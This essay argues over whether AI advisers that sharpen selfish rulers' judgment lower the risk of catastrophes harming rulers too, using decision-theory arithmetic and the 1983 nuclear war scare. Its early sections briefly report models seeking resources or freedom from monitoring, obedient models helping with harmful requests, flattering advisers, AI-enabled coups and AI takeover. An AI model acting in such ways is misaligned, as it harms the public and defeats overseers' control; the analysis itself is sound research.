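# Catastrophes that would harm selfish rulers too, and whether better judgment prevents them

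## What is claimed, and what worry does it answer?

Much of the research on the dangers of advanced AI concerns misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. An AI that follows every order exactly raises a different problem, because it gives power to whoever issues the orders, and that person may be selfish, mistaken, or both. Several writers have therefore proposed AI that improves its users' judgment. The standard objection is that better judgment makes a selfish or power-hungry user more dangerous. One answer is that some catastrophes, such as accidental nuclear war, would ruin selfish people along with everyone else. Even a thoroughly selfish leader would then have reason to avoid them, so helping that leader foresee them would make everyone safer.

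Suppose a president cares only about re-election. Hospitals in a port city begin to report an unfamiliar pneumonia. The president believes that the outbreak will fade within weeks and that voters dislike alarm, and so orders an AI system to write reassuring speeches and withhold the case numbers. The system does both well. Four months later, the wards are full, the economy has stalled, and the president loses the election.

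Suppose instead that the president had asked the same system how to win. It forecasts that the epidemic will peak in the month before the vote, and that buying tests now is the cheapest way to prevent this. The president buys the tests, and fewer people die, even though the president's character hasn't improved. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how advanced AI might change society, imagined advice of this kind for COVID-19 in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. But the outcome depends on the date of the election. If the forecast had put the peak a month after the vote, honest advice on how to win might have been to keep quiet.

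### What an obedient AI passes on

The president in this story is the AI's principal, the person or group whose instructions an AI follows. A ruler is a principal with great power, such as a head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company. An obedient AI reliably does what its principal asks and has no goals of its own that conflict with the request. An AI adviser helps a principal improve his or her own beliefs and decisions but does not act in the principal's place. One system can fill both roles, as the president's did. Only the president's request differed between the two versions of the story.

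An order contains an aim and beliefs about how to reach it. The president wanted to win, and wrongly believed that the outbreak would fade. An AI that carries out the order exactly as given acts on the false belief as well as the aim.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) states the point about mistakes formally. It models a human who gives orders to a robot. Success for both means satisfying the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The human usually orders the better action but sometimes orders a worse one, and the greater the loss from an error, the less likely the human is to make it. One robot always follows the order. Another uses past orders to estimate what the human wants, then picks the action that best serves that estimate.

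Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage, Δ, as the expected reward from the robot's chosen action minus the expected reward from the action the human ordered. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero by definition, so it can never do better than the human's orders. If a robot reasons ideally from the orders and has a correct model of the human, Δ is never negative. This ideal robot ends up obeying every order only if the human never makes a mistake. In the simulations, more erratic humans eventually gained more from a robot that sometimes disobeyed, although the robot took longer to learn what they wanted.

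However, if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about, Δ can turn negative, which means the human would have been better off if the robot had simply obeyed. The paper therefore recommends that designers err on the side of obedience for now. An AI adviser avoids part of this problem because it informs the human without overriding the order, though the human may not listen.

The theorem also places no restrictions on the human's preferences. If the human is a tyrant, the ideal robot will serve the tyrant's preferences better than the obedient one would.

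Some experimental evidence suggests that obedient AI systems also serve people's bad aims. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained language models on different written sets of principles. One set required the model to accept human authority and let humans set its ultimate goals; another described an autonomous agent of good character. They then tested the models for traits that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, such as a desire for more resources or for freedom from monitoring, and for willingness to help with harmful requests, such as those involving weapons, cybercrime or harassment. The models trained to accept human authority showed the fewest dangerous traits but were the most willing to help with the harmful requests. The tests used chatbots and simulated office tasks, which are very different from commanding an army. Still, the result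 fits what one would expect, that training a system to defer to people also makes it defer to bad people.

### AI that improves judgment, and the trouble with it

The fullest case for AI advisers and related tools comes from 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. It distinguishes epistemic tools, which help people find out what is true and what is likely to happen, from coordination tools, which help people with competing interests reach agreements and keep them. Epistemic tools include fact checkers and forecasting systems. Coordination tools include systems that search through thousands of possible deals before proposing one, and systems that check whether the parties to a treaty are complying. 80,000 Hours considers the work urgent because advanced AI might squeeze a century of technical progress into a decade, which would give governments months for decisions that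 used to take years. Commercial firms will build some of these tools anyway, but perhaps too late, and with more interest in financial trading than in arms control. Even so, 80,000 Hours calls the field immature and would like only a few hundred more people to enter it for now.

Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* makes a bolder, conditional claim. Suppose people turn to AI advisers they trust, the advisers deserve that trust because they reason well, and different advisers reason in ways others can check. Then, if a runaway acceleration of AI progress really is dangerous, the advisers will tell their principals so, and governments and publics could act together on the warning. Goldhaber stresses the "if" and insists that nobody should build an adviser to conclude that the acceleration is dangerous, since an adviser with a fixed answer would deserve no trust and so could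 not bring anybody together. He also lists reasons the conditions might fail, including advisers that flatter their users and AI companies that nudge their products to play down catastrophic risk.

Raymond Douglas goes further in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* (2025), arguing that hardly anyone wants the world to end, so if people do end it, the cause will be poor understanding, poor coordination or badly steered institutions. He suggests that a civilization above some level of competence in these areas could largely eliminate the risks it creates, though he admits that the level might be high.

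All of this invites an obvious worry. A person who understands the world better and bargains better is better at getting what he or she wants, and some people want things that are terrible for others. 80,000 Hours raises the worry itself: a group with superior forecasting or negotiation tools could use them to gain an illegitimate advantage over everyone else, and in the extreme case to seize power. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the article on which the 80,000 Hours page draws most heavily, likewise warns that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain power and hold on to it. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

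The reasoning behind the objection is roughly that the good a person does equals the value of their goals multiplied by their skill in pursuing them. More skill does more good if the goals are good, but bad goals have negative value, so more skill in pursuing them does more harm. On this view, nobody should improve people's judgment without first asking whose judgment they are improving.

80,000 Hours guesses that actors with "genuinely malicious intentions are just not that common", and that most harmful decisions happen because people misread a situation, fail to foresee the consequences or miss a settlement that would have left everyone better off. If so, better tools would prevent more harm than they enable. To guard against the exceptions, it recommends wide access to the tools, so that no single group gets a dangerous lead, and asks developers to weigh each tool's potential for misuse.

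This premise is about how common malice is, and there are reasons to question it. One of the page's own examples is a company that pollutes a river. Such a company often knows what it is doing. Because it keeps the profit while people downstream suffer the harm, a more accurate forecast of the damage need not change its mind. Indifference is enough to cause this kind of harm, and it is much more common than malice. The premise also covers people in general, while the objection is about those with great power. If most people are decent but those who fight their way to the top of a state or a company are less so, a count of the whole population understates the danger. And where power is concentrated enough, one exception may do more damage than a million decent users can undo.

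### A reply that does not depend on good motives

A different reply is that, however many rulers are bad, even a bad ruler shares some goals with everyone else. A president who would rob the treasury still does not want missiles to land on the capital. The public wants to prevent that too, and a president with better judgment is more likely to succeed.

A shared-interest catastrophe is one that leaves even the ruler who caused it worse off than if it had not happened. For example, a president might mistake a false alarm for an attack and start a nuclear war by firing first, and the retaliation then destroys the president's own country. A conflicting-interest catastrophe is one that harms most people but benefits the ruler who causes it. For example, a leader might carry out a successful coup using obedient AI in place of soldiers who might have refused, and then rule permanently.

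The classification depends on the ruler as well as the event. An epidemic that ruins an elected president might strengthen a dictator who uses the emergency to jail his rivals. The definitions also compare outcomes after the fact, so a catastrophe is shared-interest if the ruler loses when it happens. Whether the ruler would have accepted some chance of it beforehand, for the sake of a large prize, is a separate and important question.

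With these terms the reply runs as follows.

1. Some of the gravest catastrophes are shared-interest catastrophes.
2. Part of the risk of these catastrophes comes from rulers' mistakes: they think a danger smaller than it is, or see an attack where there is none.
3. AI advisers could correct some of these mistakes, and rulers would use such advisers and act on what they learned.
4. A ruler who sees the danger accurately will, for selfish reasons alone, do less of what brings it about.
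5. So AI advisers would lower the risk of shared-interest catastrophes, whatever the motives of the rulers who use them.
6. This reduction is large compared with any increase in conflicting-interest risk that the same advisers would cause.
7. So giving rulers better judgment makes the world safer overall, even if many rulers are selfish.

The closest published argument to this one is in Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024). He attributes most of the risk of AI takeover, and most of the risk of human extinction, to "unforced errors". He argues that the great majority of powerful people want neither outcome, but that many of them underestimate the danger from AI. He says his probability of an AI takeover would fall by more than half if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that danger. That estimate is one informed person's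 judgment, and nobody has measured the effect. But his premise is much weaker than the one about malice, because even a greedy, vain and cruel person can prefer not to be killed or overthrown by AI.

A sceptic would find Step 1 hard to dispute for a full-scale nuclear war or human extinction, but much easier to dispute for epidemics, which a ruler may well survive in comfort. Step 2 is a historical claim about nuclear crises and epidemics, and a more speculative one about AI, where the catastrophe has not happened. Step 3 faces the doubts on Goldhaber's list and the older problem that powerful people tend to hear what they want to hear.

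The argument depends mostly on step 4, which can fail in several ways. A ruler may have overrated the danger, in which case accurate advice makes that ruler bolder. A ruler may also see the danger accurately and accept it anyway. Douglas, who holds that almost nobody wants the world to end, concedes in the same essay that some people would knowingly accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI if faster medical research might save them or their families. Rivalry can also lead rulers to accept a danger that none of them is eager to face. The political scientist James Fearon, whom 80,000 Hours cites on the causes of war, traces many wars to the difficulty of sharing information and of making promises that the other side can believe. An adviser may help with the information, but a ruler who rightly distrusts a rival will not start to trust him just because the forecast has improved.

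Someone could accept the first five steps and still reject the conclusion, because step 6 is a claim about the relative size of the risks. An adviser that talks a general out of launching on a false alarm can also help the same general plan a coup. If coups and similar seizures of power make up most of the danger, a real reduction in accidental war would not offset them.

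## When does correcting a ruler's mistake lower the risk, whatever the ruler wants?

Step 4 of the argument is that a selfish ruler who sees a danger accurately will do less of what causes it. This is true of only some rulers, and we can identify them with a little arithmetic.

Take a ruler who is considering an act that might cause a catastrophe, such as releasing a powerful AI system before anyone has finished testing it. If all goes well, the ruler gains G. If the catastrophe happens, the ruler loses L. Refusing leaves things as they are, which counts as zero. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the act is worth on average

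(1 − p) × G − p × L

to the ruler. This is positive whenever p is below G/(G + L). That fraction is the ruler's risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the act is still worth taking for the person who decides. But the ruler doesn't know p. The ruler acts when the *believed* probability is below the threshold, and the belief may be wrong.

Let G be 1 and L be 50, so that the catastrophe is fifty times as bad for the ruler as success is good. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%. An adviser who corrects this ruler's belief might change the decision in either direction, or not at all:

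| Ruler believes | True risk | Before correction | After correction | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | acts | refuses | falls from 5% to zero |
| 5% | 1% | refuses | acts | rises from zero to 1% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | acts | acts | none |
| 10% | 4% | refuses | refuses | none |

Correcting a ruler's belief changes what happens only if it moves the belief across the threshold. A ruler who put the danger at 0.5% when it was 1.5% underestimated it by a factor of three, but learning the truth made no difference. Correcting a ruler who was too afraid makes that ruler more dangerous, as the sceptic says.

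### Why correction can still help on balance

Suppose rulers with this threshold face twenty decisions. In ten of them the true risk is 5%, but the rulers think it tiny and go ahead. In the other ten the true risk is 1%, but the rulers think it large and refuse. The expected number of catastrophes is 10 × 5%, or 0.5. If the rulers learn the true risks, they call off the first ten acts and carry out the other ten, and the expected number falls to 10 × 1%, or 0.1. If each act's outcome is independent of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from about 40% to about 10%.

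The result holds for any threshold, whether 2% or 20%. Once corrected, a ruler cancels an act only if its true risk is above the threshold, and goes ahead with one only if its true risk is below it. So each act a correction stops removes more risk than each act a correction allows adds. If corrections stop as many acts as they allow, correcting every mistake lowers the total risk, however selfish the rulers are.

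The gain can disappear, though, if wrongly refused acts outnumber wrongly accepted ones. With the figures above, fifty wrongly refused acts would cancel the benefit of stopping ten wrongly accepted ones, and sixty would make correction harmful.

The best large-scale evidence on how officials judge probabilities is in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025). Friedman asked nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Friedman infers that decision-makers probably underestimate the risks of their policies. A randomly chosen group that first spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence did noticeably better, almost entirely because they claimed less certainty.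 When people become less certain that something is unlikely, they give it a higher probability, and the argument for advisers depends on correction in that direction.

The survey is only limited evidence about how rulers judge catastrophes. Most of the questions concerned facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and the officials answered quickly from intuition. In many of the questions, exactly one of two opposed statements was true, so half of those statements were true, whereas catastrophes are far rarer. The survey therefore cannot show whether disasters that a ruler gives a 0.5% chance happen more than 2% of the time.

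Friedman also found a bias that could work the other way. He asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110%, which means people were too ready to believe whatever statement he gave them. A ruler may therefore become too bold after asking whether an operation will succeed, or too timid after asking whether an experiment will cause an epidemic.

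Yet exaggerating a danger does not always make a ruler cautious. The calculation so far has treated refusal as safe. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a talk Daniel Ellsberg gave in 1960, models a case in which waiting is risky too. The Soviet Union and the United States each choose between launching an all-out nuclear strike and waiting. For each side, there is some probability of an enemy strike at which the two options look equally good. A leader who thinks an enemy strike is more likely than that will strike first.

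The risk threshold can take account of this. If the ruler believes that refusing carries its own probability q of the same catastrophe, and that acting would remove that danger, the threshold rises to (G + qL)/(G + L). With G at 1, L at 50 and q at 10%, it is about 12% instead of 2%, so the ruler will accept a 5% risk to escape a threat that may be imaginary. If an adviser shows that the threat doesn't exist, the threshold falls back to 2% and the ruler doesn't act. Correcting the mistake makes everyone safer in this case, even though the ruler had overestimated the danger.

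### When any one of several rulers can act

Mistakes that favour acting do more damage when any one of several people could take the same step. In 1859 many landowners could have released rabbits in Australia. One of them, Thomas Austin, thought a few "could do little harm" and released them, and the rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland. It made no difference how many of his neighbours had judged the risk correctly.

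Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, tell this story to illustrate a general problem. In their model, N people each estimate the value of some initiative. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Each person goes ahead if his or her own estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, and each person has a probability e of wrongly thinking it positive, then the probability that somebody goes ahead is

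1 − (1 − e)^N.

Suppose the initiative is bad by as much as a typical error in judging it (one standard deviation). A single person then goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. The chance rises because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even though nobody in the model is selfish and the group as a whole is not optimistic.

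This strengthens the case for correcting rulers' mistakes. When an act looks worthwhile to well-informed rulers, correcting one ruler's excessive fear of it adds little risk, because another ruler will probably go ahead anyway. When an act is not worth the risk for any of them, each ruler who wrongly thinks it safe adds another chance of disaster, and correcting that ruler removes that chance.

But the correction has to reach nearly everyone. If only one of the four receives perfect advice, the chance that at least one of the other three goes ahead is still about 40%. It would help if all four relied on the same adviser, even one no more accurate than they are. They would then share its errors, so the chance that anybody went ahead would drop back to 16%.

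An adviser could also teach rulers to allow for the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each person should be when good and bad initiatives are equally common. If only one person can act, that person should go ahead whenever they estimate the initiative's value to be positive. If four people can act, each should wait for an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero. Even a selfish ruler has a reason to follow this rule. If three others with as much to gain and lose have considered the same opportunity and chosen not to act, the ruler's own estimate is probably too high.

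The opposite problem arises when any one party can block something. A treaty that every signatory must ratify fails if a single government wrongly believes it would be worse off under the treaty. If the treaty would have reduced a common danger, correcting an overly pessimistic ruler can make the world safer.

This reasoning applies only to mistakes. If one of the four rulers has a threshold of 10% and the others have thresholds of 2%, that ruler will take a 5% risk even with perfectly accurate beliefs.

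### A bad outcome and a bad gamble

A catastrophe can be against a ruler's interest even when running the risk of it is not. The catastrophe is against the ruler's interest if L is greater than zero, but running the risk is against the ruler's interest only if the probability is above G/(G + L). For example, a car crash is against every driver's interest, but people who know the accident statistics still drive to work.

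A ruler bears only part of the loss from a catastrophe. The ruler's loss of 50 might stand for the ruler's own life, family and position, but everyone else has lives and families to lose too. If society's total loss is 5,000 and its gain from success is 1, the same as the ruler's, society's threshold is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. An informed ruler will accept any risk up to about 2%, which is about a hundred times higher.

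At a true risk of 1%, the act has an expected value of +0.49 for the ruler and −49 for society. A ruler who goes ahead has made no factual error, so an adviser has nothing to correct. Calling the catastrophe "shared" hides the fact that the ruler and the public disagree about whether to risk it, even though both would regret it.

Correction can still benefit society. In the twenty-decision example, society loses about 2,490 on average from the ten acts with a 5% risk, and about 490 from the ten acts with a 1% risk that replace them. Society would do even better if the adviser corrected only the rulers who were too bold and left the frightened ones uncorrected. But that adviser would be dishonest, and a ruler who noticed would stop listening, as Goldhaber warned about advisers who always give the same answer.

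Honest advice can also help by revealing a safer plan with nearly the same gain. Suppose the ruler who was about to take the 1% risk learns of a plan that offers nine-tenths of the gain with a 0.1% risk. The new plan is worth about 0.85 to the ruler, compared with 0.49 for the old one, so the ruler switches purely out of self-interest and the risk falls tenfold. Society would still prefer neither plan, but it is much better off with the new one.

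The size of the gap depends on the ruler. Only the ratio of L to G matters, so a large prize has the same effect as a small loss. A dictator who expects a rebellion to kill him within the month has little to lose compared with a president who expects to govern happily for ten more years. If the dictator's L is only 4, his threshold is 20%. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) identifies the same effect in a model of competing firms, where firms already in severe danger have little future left to protect and so lose little from a bit more danger. This can be a problem for accurate advice, because learning that his position is hopeless lowers a ruler's L and raises his threshold.

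Small risks also accumulate. A ruler with a threshold of 2% may think each separate act with a 1% risk is worth taking, but after sixty-nine of them, the chance of at least one catastrophe is just over 50%. A far-sighted ruler would include the loss of all those future gains in L and might refuse some of the acts, though a ruler who expects to leave office next year has less reason to do so.

### Free information is good for the person who gets it

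In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before making a decision. This well-known theorem seems to settle the matter in favour of advisers. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

The theorem makes several assumptions, which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, set out clearly. The person chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff and revises beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability. The evidence costs nothing, in money, time or missed opportunities. And looking at it doesn't change the facts on which success depends. Under these assumptions,

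Σ P(e) × [best expected payoff given e] ≥ [best expected payoff without looking],

where the sum runs over every possible finding e, and P(e) is the person's probability for that finding. The reason is simple. Someone who doesn't look must pick one act for all possible findings. Someone who looks can pick the best act for each finding, and can always fall back on the act that he or she would have chosen anyway. If some finding might change the decision for the better, the gain is strictly positive.

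The result holds on average, so a particular piece of evidence may still mislead. It also covers only the payoff of the person deciding. The earlier ruler with a 2% threshold shows how much that matters. This ruler thinks an act is equally likely to carry a 5% risk or a 1% risk. The average is 3%, so the ruler refuses, and the danger is zero.

Now suppose a free report will reveal which figure is right. If it is 5%, the ruler still refuses. If it is 1%, the ruler acts and gains 0.49 on average. Before reading the report, the ruler values it at half of that, about 0.25, as Good's theorem implies. But the report also raises the probability of a catastrophe from zero to 0.5% and society's expected loss from zero to about 24.5, so the public would be right to want it destroyed.

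A slightly different starting belief reverses the effect. If the ruler had thought the 1% figure four times as likely as the 5% figure, the average would have been 1.8%, just under the threshold, and the ruler would have gone ahead. With the same report, the ruler calls off the act whenever the true figure is 5%, so the overall probability of catastrophe falls from 1.8% to 0.8%.

When a rational ruler is choosing between a risky act and a safe refusal, accurate information can lower the danger but cannot raise it if the ruler would otherwise have acted. The reverse is true if the ruler would otherwise have refused. The reply to the sceptic is therefore strongest for rulers who already intend to act.

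The theorem can fail even for a person deciding alone. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with sixty unmarked positions, where a glance at the hand narrows it down to the true position and the two next to it. If the hand is at an odd number, two of those three positions are even, and vice versa, so the glance always makes the wrong answer look likelier. Someone who knows this and is about to bet on odd or even does better not to look. That case is contrived, and philosophers dispute it, but Ahmed and Salow also mention more ordinary failures that the economist John Geanakoplos studied, including wishful thinking and taking a signal at face value. Rulers are at least as prone to these as anyone else.

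### Information between rivals

Most rulers have rivals, and information that helps one may hurt another. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) gives an example in which people trade claims to next year's corn. Each person will have 200 units if the year is good and 80 if it is bad. A trader who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell their claim to bad-year corn, which the trader knows will be worthless, and use the proceeds to buy another 133 units of good-year corn. The profit comes at the expense of the people who bought the worthless claim.

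If everybody learns the news at once, prices adjust, everyone ends up with the corn they already had, and the community gains nothing. It may even lose. If one farmer's land does well in wet years and another's does well in dry years, they can insure each other before the forecast. After it, the lucky farmer has no reason to. Hirshleifer concluded that cautious people in this position would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading.

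He added, however, that if people can still decide what to produce, a public forecast makes the community richer by letting them produce the right thing. Similarly, when a ruler cancels an act after learning that it would probably destroy the country, the benefit doesn't come at anyone's expense. But an adviser that can forecast a disaster can probably also forecast when a rival's defences will be weak, and that knowledge is most useful to a ruler who keeps it secret.

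Better information on both sides can also lower the risk. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model a confrontation in which two parties, each unsure how much it would gain by winning, keep escalating until one gives way or a disaster strikes both. A peaceful end becomes more likely when both learn more about their own stakes without becoming more hopeful on average. A party that discovers it has little to gain gives way sooner, while one that discovers it has much to gain holds out longer. The first effect is larger because the confrontation ends as soon as either side concedes.

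If the two parties start out equal, a small improvement in one side's information also helps, about half as much as improving both sides' information. But it can make disaster more likely if they start out unequal. Sorokin and Winter also find that larger stakes make both parties hold out longer. An adviser may therefore calm a crisis by helping a ruler understand the prize, but may worsen it by finding the ruler a bigger prize.

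### What has to be true for the argument to work

We can count on correction to lower the risk in a particular case only if the ruler is about to do something dangerous because of a factual mistake. The true risk must also be more than the ruler would accept, not just more than society would, so the ruler must stand to lose a lot compared with what success would bring. For correction to lower the risk across rulers in general, the mistakes that advisers correct must also not lean too heavily towards excessive fear.

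The advice must also arrive before the decision and take little time, money or effort to obtain. If a leader has ten minutes to respond to a missile warning, every extra minute of checking leaves less time to act. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) examines groups that must cooperate to avoid a disaster without knowing how much effort is enough. Buying information helps them only when it costs little compared with cooperating. A few buyers can inform many others, but this also tempts people to leave the buying to someone else. Where any one of several rulers could cause the catastrophe alone, good advice has to reach all of them, including those who distrust the adviser and one another.

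Finally, the ruler must be able to stop without letting a rival win. In a model of two competing firms, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that the firms race forever when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who had fallen behind were the most willing to choose the unsafe option.

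## Did mistakes bring nuclear powers close to a war that no leader wanted?

An inadvertent nuclear war is one begun by a side that wrongly believes it is under attack or about to be. It differs from a deliberate first strike, in which the attacker understands the situation, and from an accidental launch, in which a weapon goes off without an order from the leadership. A ruler who starts a nuclear war by mistake could lose the whole country, so inadvertent war looks like the best case for the argument that better judgment prevents such catastrophes. No inadvertent nuclear war has happened yet, so the evidence consists of near misses, and historians disagree about how close they came to war. Much of that disagreement concerns 1983.

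### What the Soviet leadership feared

In speeches in March and May 1981, Yuri Andropov, then head of the Soviet security and intelligence service (the KGB), told his officers that their main objective was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research institute that collects declassified records, published both speeches. The programme that followed was called RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Andropov became leader of the Soviet Union in 1982.

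A KGB directive of February 1983 gave officers abroad twenty tasks. Some, such as watching missile depots, might have shown whether an attack was coming, but others, such as tracking blood bank supplies and the activities of church leaders, would have shown very little. In Moscow, specialists fed some 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors into a computer model. According to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), the model soon calculated that Soviet power would fall to 45% of American power by 1984.

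The programme also encouraged bad reporting. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, never believed that an attack was coming. His colleagues ignored Moscow's requests until they realised that Moscow was serious, and then sent reports that he later thought might have added to the alarm. RYaN encouraged the same credulity that Friedman found in his survey, because Moscow gave a whole intelligence service one frightening statement and rewarded evidence for it.

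No Western government was planning such an attack, but the United States had given Moscow reasons to worry. In April and May 1983 forty American ships rehearsed all-out war in the Pacific, and navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site on a disputed island. According to an official American history of such operations, they "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". NATO, the Western military alliance, was also about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Andropov thought they could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. Soviet specialists believed they could hit Moscow, although the range Washington announced was too short.

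It is hard to say how firmly Andropov himself expected war. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that Andropov believed the Reagan administration was actively preparing for it. But Andropov told East Germany's security minister that the Americans wanted superiority and were not willing to start a war, though he added that he might be wrong.

That doubt was dangerous because, on the National Security Archive's reading of the February directive, Moscow wanted enough warning to strike first. Ellsberg had modelled this danger in 1960.

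### Petrov's alarm

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory. The Soviet military believed it was an American spy plane, while the Reagan administration insisted that nobody could have made such a mistake. The incident worsened each government's opinion of the other.

Just after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre outside Moscow when his screen reported the launch of five American intercontinental missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the system gave the alert its highest confidence rating and that Petrov was under instructions to report it up the chain of command immediately. He correctly judged it false. The satellites had registered reflected sunlight as missile launches.

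Nobody knows what Andropov would have done if Petrov had reported the warning as genuine. A machine made the mistake, and Petrov, the duty officer, corrected it before any leader had to choose. An obedient AI in Petrov's place, with the same instructions, would presumably have reported the attack.

### Able Archer

Every year NATO rehearsed the procedures for ordering the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The 1983 exercise, held from 2 to 11 November, had several new features. NATO used new message formats and simulated moving its forces up through each stage of alert, whereas earlier exercises had started at the highest stage. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Able Archer was the last part of a larger series of exercises in which 19,000 American soldiers had flown to Europe in radio silence.

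The Soviet Union responded with more than thirty-six intelligence flights and grounded most of its other aircraft. On 4 November American eavesdroppers reported that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to fly within thirty minutes. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, told his commander, who asked whether to raise the readiness of real American forces. Perroots advised him to wait because there was too little evidence, and several days later the Soviet aircraft returned to normal readiness.

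Perroots learned only afterwards how serious the alert had been. A 2 December report described another Soviet air army making "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Gordievsky later revealed that analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to begin from a NATO alert level called State Orange, which the exercise had simulated almost from the start. In a January 1989 memorandum, which State Department historians reproduced in an *Editorial Note* to their official history, Perroots wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known all this at the time.

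This case suggests that more information does not always calm a crisis. Suppose Perroots had known that Soviet crews were preparing nuclear weapons, but not that they were doing so because they feared an American attack. He would have had good reason to recommend an American alert, which would have looked to Moscow like the attack RYaN was meant to detect. He needed both facts, and knowing only the first might have been worse than knowing neither. Two CIA officials who replied to his memorandum raised a similar concern. They wrote that another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert with serious consequences unless Washington supplied a timely assessment of Soviet intentions.

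Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* cites the Able Archer exercise as an example of a one-sided crisis, in which only one side thinks there is a crisis and the other sees no reason to be careful. During the exercise, the president's daily intelligence briefing mentioned neither the exercise nor the Soviet response.

### What Reagan was told, and what he did

Around this time President Reagan asked Arthur Hartman, his ambassador in Moscow, whether Soviet leaders "really fear us" or were just putting out propaganda. In two estimates in May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies judged that it was propaganda, and they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict.

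In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the president on the quality of intelligence, reached a different conclusion after reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and it thought that at least some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It judged that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". It called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The Board thought the agencies' gravest error was to assume that the Kremlin knew, as Americans did, that the United States would not start a war.

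The Board conceded that it was relying partly on information nobody had in 1984, and that reasonable people could disagree about its conclusions. It was more worried that the analysts had settled on one explanation, explained away the facts that did not fit, and never told the president what could happen if they were wrong. The Board wanted future estimates to set out alternative explanations and compare the risks of each. This is good advice for an AI adviser too. Even a one-in-ten chance that the Soviet fear was real would have justified reassuring Moscow, because doing so would have taken little effort and might have averted an enormous danger.

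There is some evidence that Reagan believed the Soviet fear was real and acted on that belief. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that, without going soft on them, the United States should tell them nobody intended to attack. He was discussing a small group of experts who would help open channels to Moscow. In June 1984, after reading a CIA memorandum about the war scare, he expressed surprise and called the events "really scary". His first summit with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came in November 1985, a month after a fuller report from Gordievsky had circulated in Washington.

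Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser at the time, remembered it differently. He said in 1988 that Reagan had always intended to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second, and that the war scare had not changed this plan. McFarlane said Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending, and saw reason to ignore them either way.

McFarlane's memorandum and the one by Perroots became public in 2021, but the State Department later removed them from the official history without notice. The National Security Archive (2025) republished them on 14 November 2025. The Archive argues that Reagan's diary contradicts McFarlane, and on one point it does, since a president who planned to ignore Soviet fears is unlikely to have proposed calming them. But Reagan wrote the entry two weeks before the more alarming intelligence about the Soviet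 alert arrived, so he was probably reacting to a general impression of Soviet anxiety. The entry shows that Reagan believed his rival was frightened and wanted to reassure him. It is much less certain how much of the later diplomacy came from this belief.

### The case against a near miss

Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the estimate of May 1984, never accepted that the world had come close to war. He argued that the Soviet Union had put only selected air units on alert, and that a government that expected a nuclear attack would have done far more. He later said that American analysts could tell whether the Soviets were really preparing for war or "just rattling their pots and pans".

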